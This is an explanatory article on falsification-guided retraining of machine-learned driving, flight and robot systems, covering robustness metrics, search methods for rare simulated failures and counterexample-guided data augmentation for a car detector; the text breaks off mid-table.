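# Falsification-guided retraining of neural controllers and perception systems

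## What falsification-guided retraining is

Falsification-guided retraining is a method for improving the machine-learned parts of cars, aircraft and robots. Engineers search a simulator for conditions in which the system fails, turn those failures into training data, train the system further and test it again. The word "falsification" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that checks systems against precisely stated requirements, where it means searching for a run that violates a requirement. The method suits failures that are too rare to appear often in ordinary testing and too dangerous to wait for on the road or in the air. Its success depends on how far the failure rate falls and how often the retraining breaks something that used to work.

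### A camera, a network and a steering rule

Take a vehicle that must follow a painted centerline. A camera on its nose takes twenty pictures a second. A neural network turns each picture into two numbers: an estimate of the vehicle's offset from the line in meters, and an estimate of its heading, the angle between the vehicle and the line. A steering rule multiplies each estimate by a fixed gain and adds the results:

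steering = p₁ × heading + p₂ × offset

In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated lane-keeping car with a rule of this form, but its offset came from classical image processing and its heading from a compass and map.

The network is the perception system, which turns sensor data into an estimate of the vehicle's state. The steering rule is the controller, which chooses actions based on that estimate. Many recent driving models merge the two and go straight from images to a planned path. In either design, the vehicle runs in a closed loop because steering moves the vehicle, which changes the next picture. The driving literature calls a test open-loop if it leaves out this feedback by giving the network recorded pictures and comparing its outputs with the right answers.

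A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do. Here it requires the vehicle's true offset from the centerline, which the simulator provides exactly, to stay within 1.5 m throughout a run. It does not mention the network. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), which presents a toolkit for this kind of testing, explains that a formal specification of correct perception is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to write, so it evaluates the perception system by how the whole vehicle behaves.

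A run that violates the specification is a counterexample, and engineers use the same word for the scenario or input that produced it. Counterexamples with a common cause, such as a shadow across the line in late afternoon, form a failure mode. The failure rate is the share of runs that fail when scenarios are drawn from a stated distribution. The rate means little without that distribution, since the same vehicle could fail in 1% of runs spread over a whole day and 30% of runs from the hour before sunset.

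### The robustness value

Pass or fail is a coarse result. The robustness value measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the specification. For the centerline limit it is the smallest margin at any moment of the run:

robustness = minimum over time of (1.5 − |offset|)

Two short runs, with the offset in meters at one-second intervals, show the calculation.

| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Robustness |
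|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, offset | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Run A, margin | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | **0.4** |
| Run B, offset | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −1.0 | |
| Run B, margin | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | **−0.3** |

Run A passes with 0.4 m to spare. Run B is a counterexample because the minimum depends only on the worst moment, even though the vehicle was heading back toward the line by the end and its average distance from the line was only 0.94 m.

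More complicated specifications follow the same pattern. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) writes them in signal temporal logic, where "always" takes the minimum value over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. Whether a value of exactly zero counts as a pass is a matter of convention. A passing run with a robustness of 0.1 m is closer to failure than one with 1.2 m, so a search program can look for worse cases near the 0.1 m run.

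### Once around the loop

Engineers first describe the scenarios. For the centerline vehicle, they might vary the time of day, cloud cover, starting offset and starting heading, each with a range or a probability distribution. Searching over these four numbers is feasible, but a color image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible values, which is too many to search.

A search program then picks scenarios, the simulator runs each one in closed loop, and a monitor computes the robustness value. This produces a list of counterexamples, which engineers group into failure modes. VerifAI stores the counterexamples in an error table, with one row per counterexample and one column per scenario feature, and searches it for recurring values. Such patterns can be quite specific. In a braking experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, a simulated car had to stop for traffic cones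 placed around a broken-down car. After one round of correction, only a few counterexamples remained, and in all of them the broken-down car was close in color to the cones.

The failure modes determine what new data to make. For a perception system, the simulator can render many pictures of late-afternoon shadows and label each with the true offset. A controller needs demonstrations of the right action, which have to come from an expert driver, a planning program or some other teacher. Engineers then fine-tune the existing network, usually on a mixture of old and new data, or train a new one from scratch.

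The repair can change a different component from the one that made the error. In their lane-keeping experiment, Ghosh and colleagues did not change the perception system. They used 11 failed runs to model where its offset estimates went wrong, and then computed new gains for the steering rule. The gain p₁ changed from −0.5 to −3.93 and p₂ from −0.8 to −0.63, so the rule now relied mostly on the heading, which was accurate. The search then found no further counterexamples.

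After retraining, developers test the system on new scenarios and decide whether to repeat the process. *Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation* (2020) describes a compact version for a neural controller that steers simulated agents into a V. The procedure runs the controller from 10,000 random starting states, retrains it on the failed runs, and tests it from 10,000 new starting states. It repeats these steps as long as the success rate rises.

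In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) apply the loop to current driving models, which are large networks that take camera images and a navigation instruction and produce a path. In their main scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind another vehicle. They generated 500 such scenarios in the first round and 400 in each of four later rounds, with more at the difficulty levels where the model still failed most. On test scenes not used in any training decision, the share of scenarios without a predicted collision rose from 39.0% to 76.5% for ReCogDrive and from 26.1% to 57.9% for AutoVLA.

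The idea has two older sources. The first is hard negative mining, which researchers used to train early face and pedestrian detectors. They ran a half-trained detector over pictures without any faces or pedestrians and added the false alarms to the training set as negative examples. This method already included the search, the new data and the retraining, but it searched only a fixed set of pictures. The second source is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which comes from formal methods. In CEGIS, one program generates a candidate, such as a piece of code or a controller, and a second program, often a verifier, looks for an input on which the candidate violates its specification. Each input it finds constrains the next candidate. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) applies CEGIS to a neural controller and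 adds points sampled near each counterexample to the training data, so that the network does not just memorize one point. That loop ends in a proof, whereas a simulator search that finds no failures shows only that this particular search found none within its budget.

### Perception errors and system failures

A wrong estimate often does no harm. Dreossi and colleagues' 2017 experiments simulated a car with automatic emergency braking, in which an image classifier detected obstacles more than 30 m away and radar detected closer ones. At 25 mph with a stationary car 40 m ahead, a missed detection led to a crash and a robustness value of −24.60. At the same speed and 45 m, a missed detection gave a value of 7.67, and the car stopped in time. One classifier also got an isolated picture wrong among many similar ones it got right, but the obstacle was less than 5 m away, where the braking system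 did not use the classifier, so the mistake had no effect. Retraining on every misclassified picture would spend much of the effort on harmless errors like these.

For the centerline vehicle, one bad estimate turns the wheel for a twentieth of a second, and the next picture corrects it. Errors become a problem when they persist in the same direction. Suppose that in low sun the network outputs an offset of zero, whatever the true offset, and a heading that is wrong by 2°. The steering rule then holds the vehicle at 2° to the line. At 5 m/s it drifts sideways by about 17 cm each second and crosses the 1.5 m limit in less than nine seconds. The perception errors from the first second of that run would not look alarming in a table.

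Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured how sensitive driving models are to such small deviations. They disturbed the car as it entered junction turns that three models normally completed. Moving it sideways by 5 cm caused a failure in 1 of 176 runs. Rotating it by 4° toward each model's weaker side caused the three models to fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns, respectively. Feedback often amplified errors inside junctions, but on straight road most of the models steered a drifting car back. Four of the tested models produced acceptable plans for 86–95% of turns on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans from recorded scenes. When driving by themselves, they completed 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator.

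Retraining can therefore improve a model on fixed inputs and make it worse in closed loop. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the five rounds that more than doubled AutoVLA's collision-free rate on fixed inputs also raised its closed-loop rate of pedestrian collisions from 0.356 to 0.749. Two more rounds of training, in closed loop, lowered that rate to 0.123. Fixed-input training does not always cause this harm. After the same fixed-input training, ReCogDrive's closed-loop collision rate fell from 0.436 to 0.098.

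Such gaps can also have causes other than accumulating error. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a network to fly a simulated quadrotor through forests by imitating an expert. On recorded expert flights, its median velocity error was 0.02 m/s, yet it completed none of 60 missions. The network's inputs included its own previous command, and it had learned to repeat that command, which is nearly always right on an expert's smooth flight but useless once the vehicle has to correct itself.

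Some fixed-input scores do correlate with closed-loop driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and found that NAVSIM's composite score, which covers collisions, road limits and progress, correlated strongly with closed-loop scores (rank correlation 0.90, eight methods). The distance of a planned path from the recorded human path showed no significant correlation (−0.36, seven methods). Eight methods is a small sample, and a method that ranks well overall can still have a specific weakness, such as poor turning.

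### What retraining does to individual cases

A lower failure rate can come about in very different ways, which only a case-by-case comparison of the old and new systems brings out. A case that failed before and passes now is fixed. One that failed before and fails now is still failing. One that passed before and fails now is newly broken. Take 1,000 test cases, of which 100 failed before retraining:

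| | Passes after | Fails after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 880 | 20 (newly broken) | 900 |
| Failed before | 70 (fixed) | 30 (still failing) | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The failure rate has halved, from 10% to 5%, but the retraining created 20 of the 50 current failures. If the engineers had rerun only the 100 old failures, they would have counted 70 repairs and missed all 20 new failures. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Here that rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

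The remaining outcome concerns cases outside the original test set. Suppose a new search after retraining turns up ten more failures. Retraining may have caused them, or the old system may have had the same weakness without anyone noticing. To find out, engineers have to keep the old system and run it on the same ten scenarios. If it fails eight, those eight are newly found failures that retraining did not cause, and the other two are newly broken.

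Few experiments report enough counts to separate repairs from regressions. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) divided the starting positions and headings of a simulated underwater vehicle into 2,000 small regions. A repair method without any safeguard fixed 730 of the 896 regions with known failures. After the repair, a verifier could no longer prove safety for 9 of the 141 other regions it had previously proved safe. This is slightly weaker evidence of regression than observed failures would be, because the verifier can fail to prove that a safe region is safe. For driving, *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) reports 93 repaired scenes and 20 regressions on a set of hard cases, a net gain of 73.

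## Searching for rare failures

Retraining can only repair failures that a search has found. Searches differ in how many failures they return, how likely those failures are in ordinary use and how similar the failures are. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) separates the goals of finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The algorithms in the survey treat the system as a black box, so they only need to run it in a simulator and observe the outcome.

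Some searches vary only the starting conditions of a run, such as the time of day. Others also vary random disturbances during the run, such as wind gusts, sensor noise and pedestrian movements.

### Random and evenly spaced sampling

The simplest search, Monte Carlo sampling, draws scenarios at random from the distribution that engineers expect in real use. It returns failures in their natural proportions, so if shadows cause four out of five real failures, they will also cause about four out of five failures in the training set.

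Random testing takes many runs to find rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that being confident that a failure rate is below one in a million takes at least a million runs. They trained simulated humanoids to stand, using up to 300,000 runs each. The median humanoid then fell about once in 110,000 runs, so even a random test with as many runs as the training would have had a more than 5% chance of finding no failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, needed two billion random runs, or 520 days on one processor core, to collect 1,000 failures of a simulated moon lander.

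Halton sampling spreads points more evenly than random sampling, which leaves gaps and clumps. For the first parameter, it writes 1, 2, 3, 4 in base 2, reverses the digits of each and puts them after "0.", which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8. For the second parameter, it does the same in base 3, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9. New points keep landing in the gaps between earlier ones, so engineers can stop at any time, whereas a half-finished grid leaves part of the space untested.

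Spacing test points evenly does not help much when failures occupy a tiny part of the parameter space. If a vehicle fails only when each of four parameters is within a particular tenth of its range, the failures fill 1/10,000 of the space, and finding one takes on the order of 10,000 runs. Evenly spaced points also do not reflect how common each scenario is, so the fraction that fail is not the failure rate in real use.

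### Searches that use the robustness value

Bayesian optimization chooses each scenario carefully, which is worthwhile when a single simulation is slow. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, uses the runs so far to predict the robustness value of every untried scenario, with an uncertainty for each prediction. An acquisition function then scores the scenarios to select the next one. A common choice subtracts two standard deviations from each prediction and selects the scenario with the lowest result. Suppose the model predicts 0.3 m for a run at 4 p.m., with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, and 0.6 m for a run at 7 a.m., with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The scores are 0.2 and −0.2, so the search tries 7 a.m., where the predicted robustness is higher but far less certain.

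*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) addresses all three of the survey's goals at once. Its method finds failures while estimating their distribution, whose peak is the most likely failure. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* that adaptive searches based on Gaussian processes work mainly in simple scenarios and become inefficient with many parameters.

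Gradient search calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the robustness value, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. It can handle many parameters, but it needs derivatives through the whole simulation, which most simulators do not provide. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) avoids this problem by training a neural network to imitate the simulated system. The method searches the network for failures using gradient methods originally designed to fool image classifiers, then runs each result on the real system. If the failure does not occur there, the method excludes that region and searches again. Because each gradient search ends at a nearby minimum, the failures it finds depend heavily on where it started. The paper also offers a decision tree as the imitation, which takes less computation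 to build and makes it easier to find several counterexamples.

The cross-entropy method alternates between drawing scenarios and refitting the distribution that it draws them from. Take the centerline vehicle, with time of day as the only parameter. The search starts with a normal distribution with a mean of 12.0 hours and a standard deviation of 3.0 hours. Ten draws give these results:

| Time of day (hours) | 7.5 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
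|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (m) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | **0.6** | **0.3** | **0.1** |

No run has failed. The search keeps the worst three, at 14.4, 15.6 and 17.4 hours, and fits a new normal distribution to them:

new mean = (14.4 + 15.6 + 17.4) / 3 = 15.8

new standard deviation = √[(1.4² + 0.2² + 1.6²) / 3] = 1.23

Suppose the vehicle fails after 17.5 hours. The first distribution places 3.3% of its draws there, and the new one places 8.4%. Further rounds move the draws even later.

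The search now samples late afternoons more often than they occur. To estimate the real failure rate, engineers use importance sampling, which weights each failure by its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the current one. In the second round, a failure at 18.0 hours counts as 0.27 of a failure. Engineers can also use similar weights in training.

The method has two main weaknesses. It needs a graded score, because the ten runs above would all have looked the same if scored only as pass or fail. It also depends on the shape of the distribution. If the vehicle failed at both 7 a.m. and 5 p.m., a single normal distribution fitted to the worst runs would center on noon, when the vehicle doesn't fail.

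### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) describes the general method and applies it to aircraft collision avoidance. The paper treats the search as a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The decision-maker is the search program, and the state is that of the whole simulator, including the vehicle, its controller and its surroundings. The action is the disturbance x for the next time step. The simulator applies the disturbance, simulates the vehicle's response and returns the next state.

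The reward has three cases:

- R(s, x) = R_E if the run ends in a failure
- R(s, x) = −d if the run ends without one
- R(s, x) = log p(x | s) at every earlier step

R_E is a fixed, nonnegative bonus. The miss distance d measures how close the run came to failure, which distinguishes a near miss from an uneventful run. The last term is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability in the current state. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run has the highest total, provided that the gap between R_E and −d is large enough for any failure to score higher than a miss.

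Suppose that in each step another car drives normally with probability 0.976, speeds up moderately with probability 0.01 or speeds up sharply with probability 0.001. Two ten-step runs end in a collision. One contains a single sharp acceleration and has a log-likelihood of −7.1. The other contains two moderate accelerations and has a log-likelihood of −9.4. AST ranks the run with the sharp acceleration higher because one very unusual event is more likely here than two fairly unusual ones. It ignores how severe each failure is, whereas an ordinary falsification search would rank the run with the lower robustness value higher.

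*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied AST to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. At each step, the search chose every pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The reward at the end of a run was 0 for a collision and −10,000 − 1,000 × distance otherwise, where distance is the final gap between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The reward for every earlier step was −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the average. An average disturbance therefore received a reward of 0, and one three standard deviations away received −1.39.

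They compared two ways of maximizing this reward. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible runs, in which each branch is a random number generator seed that determines all the disturbances in one step. It favors branches that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and completes each new run at random. It does not need access to the simulator's internal state. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose disturbances based on the relative position and speed of the car and the pedestrians.

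| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep RL: simulator steps | Deep RL: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the road | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting farther back | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more probable than those found by tree search in all three scenarios. Part of the gap arises because tree search uses seeds, which cannot set the sensor noise to exactly zero, so small errors add up over the run. With the noise removed, the tree-search rewards improve to −71, −15 and −104, but they are still lower than those of deep reinforcement learning.

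The difference in the number of steps needed is less clear. Koren and colleagues multiplied the average number of steps a tree search needed to find a collision by 100, to account for the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. Without that factor, a tree search in the second scenario took about 18,500 steps on average, compared with 800,000 for deep reinforcement learning. Tree search may therefore be enough to find a collision in an easy case, but deep reinforcement learning is better at finding a likely one.

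### Unavoidable and repeated failures

In the first and third scenarios, the pedestrian caused the collision, and Koren and colleagues concluded that such results did not show how to improve the car. The second scenario was more useful because the car ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road, which left it little time to brake. The obvious repair was to make it take account of pedestrians beyond the curb.

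Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, identified two general faults in AST. It finds failures that the vehicle could not have avoided, and it finds the same kind of failure repeatedly. Both faults would spoil a training set. When a pedestrian runs into a stopped car, there is no correct action to use as a label, and if training penalizes the controller anyway, the controller may learn to avoid crosswalks altogether. Repeated failures are also a problem because 25 near-copies of one collision act like a single example with 25 times the weight. The controller can learn to handle that collision, perhaps at the expense of ordinary driving, and still have every other weakness.

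To exclude unavoidable collisions, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with formulas for safe distances and proper reactions. Their modified search counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke the rules in more than a set share of the time steps. The reward for a run without such a failure depends on that share instead of the distance to the pedestrian. They sampled 1,000 runs from each search. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found with the ordinary reward. In every collision found with the modified reward, it reacted improperly at some point, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these collisions, sensor noise kept the car from braking for a pedestrian directly ahead. The results depend on the RSS settings for braking, acceleration and reaction time, so a poor choice could hide real faults or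 blame the car for unavoidable collisions.

To reduce repetition, they replaced the fixed reward for a failure with one that grows with its average distance from the failures already found. The search divides two paths into the same number of segments, measures the distance between the centers of each matching pair and averages the results. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, and each search returned 25 failures:

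| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the new reward, the search found two types of failure that the ordinary search had missed, but the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures. Corso and colleagues did not combine the two changes, and a training set would need both.

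Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, argue that AST's objective causes the repetition, regardless of the algorithm used to optimize it. With enough training, the best-scoring failures from a given starting state all become slight variations of the most likely one. They therefore started each run from a different state and trained a policy to find the most likely path to failure from that state. In a simple landing problem where an aircraft could drift off either side of the runway, one policy learned both failures. Importance sampling from this policy estimated the failure probability at 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, compared with a true value of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Random sampling would have needed more than a trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure. However, the aircraft did nothing to correct its course, and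 the policy still learns only one failure per starting state.

### Predicting failures from weaker versions

A failure predictor is a network that estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions, without running the simulation. Training one requires many examples of failure, but a good controller rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their predictor on records from the controller's training, when earlier versions failed much more often. The predictor's inputs were the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure of the finished controller, they drew many starting conditions at random, simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until a run failed.

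The tests used a simulated racing car and the humanoid, with five trained controllers for each. For the median driving controller, the method took 5 runs to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, the figures were 33 and 110,000. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times as fast as random testing for driving and 61 times as fast for the humanoid.

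Uesato and colleagues also tried starting tests from the conditions that had caused failures during training. This usually worked better than random testing, but one humanoid passed every old case and still fell from other starting positions. A retrained controller can also pass every old failure case and still fail under other conditions.

The predictor can also help find a varied set of failures. Uesato and colleagues drew starting conditions at random and accepted each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A condition with a 4% predicted risk has a 20% chance of acceptance, and one with a 0.01% risk has a 1% chance. The search tries the first only 20 times as often, although its predicted risk is 400 times as high, so it still tests some conditions whose risk the predictor underestimates. With importance weights, this sampling needed 15,000 runs to estimate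 the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. Uesato and colleagues take this accuracy as evidence that the search covered the failures well, because neglecting a whole group of them would have made the estimates unstable.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways, but retraining can break that assumption by creating a weakness that the earlier versions did not have. A predictor trained on those versions may then assign the new failure a low risk.

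Yang and colleagues address a similar mismatch by correcting the predictor during testing. They first train it on a stand-in for the system under test, with equal numbers of failures and successes in each batch, because successes can otherwise outnumber failures by more than a million to one. They then pause testing at regular intervals to fine-tune the predictor on the results so far. When tests require too many resources for that, they reweight its predictions instead, which is simpler. Most tests use scenarios above a risk threshold, and a fixed share use scenarios drawn from the natural distribution, so the search will eventually reach every kind of failure, though this can take a very long time. If one test in ten comes from the natural distribution, a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 that the predictor has missed will take about a million tests to appear.

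### Sampling the whole distribution of failures

Another group of methods tries to reproduce the distribution of failures, in which each failing run appears in proportion to its natural probability. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) does this by calculating v(s), the probability of eventual failure from each state s. It works backward from collisions to the states that lead to them. The search then chooses each disturbance with probability

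p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the next state. Suppose normal driving has a probability of 0.976 and leads to a state with a 0.1% risk of failure, while sudden acceleration has a probability of 0.001 and leads to a state with a 50% risk. The products are 0.00098 and 0.0005. If these are the only important options, the search chooses the acceleration about one time in three instead of one time in a thousand.

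The method was tested on a simulated car turning left across traffic. A log-likelihood closer to zero means the failures are more likely to occur naturally.

| Search | Two cars: share of runs that fail | Two cars: log-likelihood | Five cars: share of runs that fail | Five cars: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
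| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

Making all disturbances equally likely produced many failures, but most were far-fetched. The cross-entropy method did little better than random sampling. Dynamic programming found many failures that were still fairly likely. In one, another car signaled a turn but drove straight, and the test car pulled out in front of it. Five cars have too many joint states to calculate directly, so the search solved each pair of cars separately and trained a network to combine the results. It also let only one other car deviate at each step, so it could not find failures that need two cars to deviate at once.

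Delecki and colleagues' Diffusion-based Failure Sampling (DiFS) generates whole sequences of disturbances with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Given a target robustness value, the model turns random noise into disturbances that should produce that value. In each round, the simulator measures the true robustness of 10,000 generated sequences. The algorithm sets a threshold so that the worst 30% or 50% fall below it, then trains the next model on all sequences so far that are at or below the threshold. The rounds continue until the threshold reaches the failure level.

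Coverage is the share of 1,000 real failures, found by random sampling, that have a generated failure close by, so the best possible score is 1. All three methods had the same number of simulations.

| System | Method | Share of samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.88 |
| Moon lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | none |
| Moon lander | AST | 91% | 0.03 |
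| F-16 ground collision avoidance | DiFS | 69% | 0.98 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 0.34 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | AST | 41% | 0.002 |

A count of failures can be misleading. For the lander, AST produced the most failures per sample, but they covered only 3% of the real ones. Low coverage does not always mean that a search missed a distinct failure mode. Delecki and colleagues found two separate groups of failures for the lander, which can drift to either side, but only one for the F-16, where AST covered a very narrow part of that group.

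None of the controllers in these tests was a neural network, so the results may not carry over to learned systems, whose failures can be more scattered. A representative sample of all failures also includes unavoidable ones, so a training set would still need a rule such as RSS to filter them out. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a diffusion model that generates varied failures at a four-way intersection from any initial arrangement of traffic. It needs no outside dataset and only modest computing power. Such a model could supply new failures for retraining without a separate search for each starting point, but it would need updating as the driving system changed.

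## Turning perception errors into training images

Once a search has found scenes that a perception system gets wrong, retraining requires correctly labeled pictures of such scenes. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) used an image generator to produce both the pictures and the labels for a detector that draws boxes around cars in road images.

### From a failed scene to a labeled picture

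The method starts with a list of scene settings that the generator can change. Dreossi and colleagues used 14, which covered the background, the models and positions of up to three cars, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and color of the picture. A sampler picks a value for each setting. The generator then pastes the cars onto the background, making distant cars smaller. Because the generator placed the cars, it can record the exact box around each one, so nobody has to label the picture by hand.

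The detector then processes the picture, and a program compares its boxes with the true ones. A predicted box is correct if the area it shares with a true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of cars that the detector found. A picture is a counterexample if either figure is below 75%. For example, if a picture contains two cars and the detector finds both but also draws a box around a bush, recall is 100% but precision is 67%, so the picture is a counterexample.

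Each failed picture joins a pool of new training data, and its settings go into the error table. When the pool is large enough, engineers train the detector on the old and new pictures together. A similar process works for networks that output numbers, such as TaxiNet, which guides a taxiing aircraft.

A search could also change individual pixels, since noise too faint for people to see is often enough to fool a network. The advantage of changing the scene instead is that each change corresponds to something a driver could meet on a real road. An engineer who learns that the detector misses white cars on forest roads can act on that. The disadvantage is that the search can't find failures outside its settings, so a generator without rain will never produce a failure caused by rain.

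### How the error table steers the search

Dreossi and colleagues analyzed numerical settings and categories separately. For categories, such as car model and background, they counted combinations to find the most common ones among the failures. In one set of 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera.

For numerical settings, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. In another set of failures, this direction had a weight of 0.77 for a car's sideways position, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast and 0.28 for sharpness. The sampler then made the largest variations in the settings with large weights.

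The meaning of these weights is uncertain. Dreossi and colleagues first describe a large weight as a sign that the setting makes no difference to the failure, but then interpret the large weights in their results as signs of sensitivity. The failures alone can't show which interpretation is right, since a setting may vary widely among them only because the sampler varied it widely. Comparing them with the pictures that the detector got right would be more informative.

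Steering still made the search more productive. The analysis singled out three cars with unusual designs, including a yellow Corvette, and three cluttered backgrounds, including an indoor parking lot. Sampling from the parts of the space it identified produced 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Halton sampling, which used no error table, found 287, so steering had only a small advantage over a good unsteered search.

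### The car-detection experiment

Dreossi and colleagues trained the detector SqueezeDet on 1,500 generated pictures, and it scored 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall on 750 others. They then collected 1,500 failures with each of four samplers: random, Halton, cross-entropy and spaced random, which required a minimum difference between any two failures. They added 750 failures from each set to the original training pictures and kept the other 750 for testing. For comparison, they tried ordinary augmentation, which cropped, mirrored and blurred half of the original pictures.

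Each cell shows precision and recall in percent, averaged over five experiments. Each column is a test set of failures found by one sampler, except the last, which is an equal mixture of the others.

| Added to the training set | Random | Halton | Cross-entropy | Spaced random | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 / 74 | 63 / 76 | 37 / 49 | 74 / 84 | 64 / 76 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 69 / 81 | 68 / 80 | 39 / 51 | 78 / 88 | 70 / 81 |
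| Random failures | 76 / 87 | 75 / 87 | 59 / 72 | 85 / 97 | 77 / 88 |
| Halton failures | 79 / 87 | 78 / 87 | 56 / 67 | 87 / 96 | 80 / 88 |
| Cross-entropy failures | 78 / 78 | 76 / 77 | 61 / 70 | 87 / 85 | 78 / 79 |
| Spaced random failures | 75 / 86 | 76 / 87 | 61 / 72 | 87 / 96 | 77 / 88 |

On every test set, training on any of the four sets of failures improved precision more than ordinary augmentation did. Training on Halton failures gave the best precision on the random, Halton and mixed test sets, and led on recall there by at most 0.1 points, but it did worst of the four on the cross-entropy test set. Training on cross-entropy failures gave the best precision on that test set, but its recall was lower than ordinary augmentation's on the other four test sets. A likely reason is that the cross-entropy method concentrates on the worst region it has found. In their description of VerifAI,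 Dreossi and colleagues recommend using samplers that ignore earlier results to get varied training data, and samplers that use earlier results to find similar failures quickly.

Training on 250 pictures from the search steered by the error table gave 77% precision and 88% recall on the mixed test set, about the same as training on 750 random failures.

The table probably overstates the benefit of retraining. The test set contains only pictures that the original detector failed on, so the score in the first row had to be low. A second detector trained on the same 1,500 pictures would probably score somewhat higher, because it would fail on slightly different ones. The experiment also lacks a comparison with 750 new pictures chosen without regard to failure, which would separate the effect of using failures from the effect of adding data. Harmless errors also counted the same as dangerous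 ones. Research on detecting intruding aircraft addresses this by giving more weight to images of risky encounters.

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the process with random sampling. In each round they tried adding different numbers of failures, from 8% to 50% of the training set, and continued with the best detector. Its precision and recall were:

| Detector | Original test set | Round 1 failures | Round 2 failures | Round 3 failures |
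|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | | |
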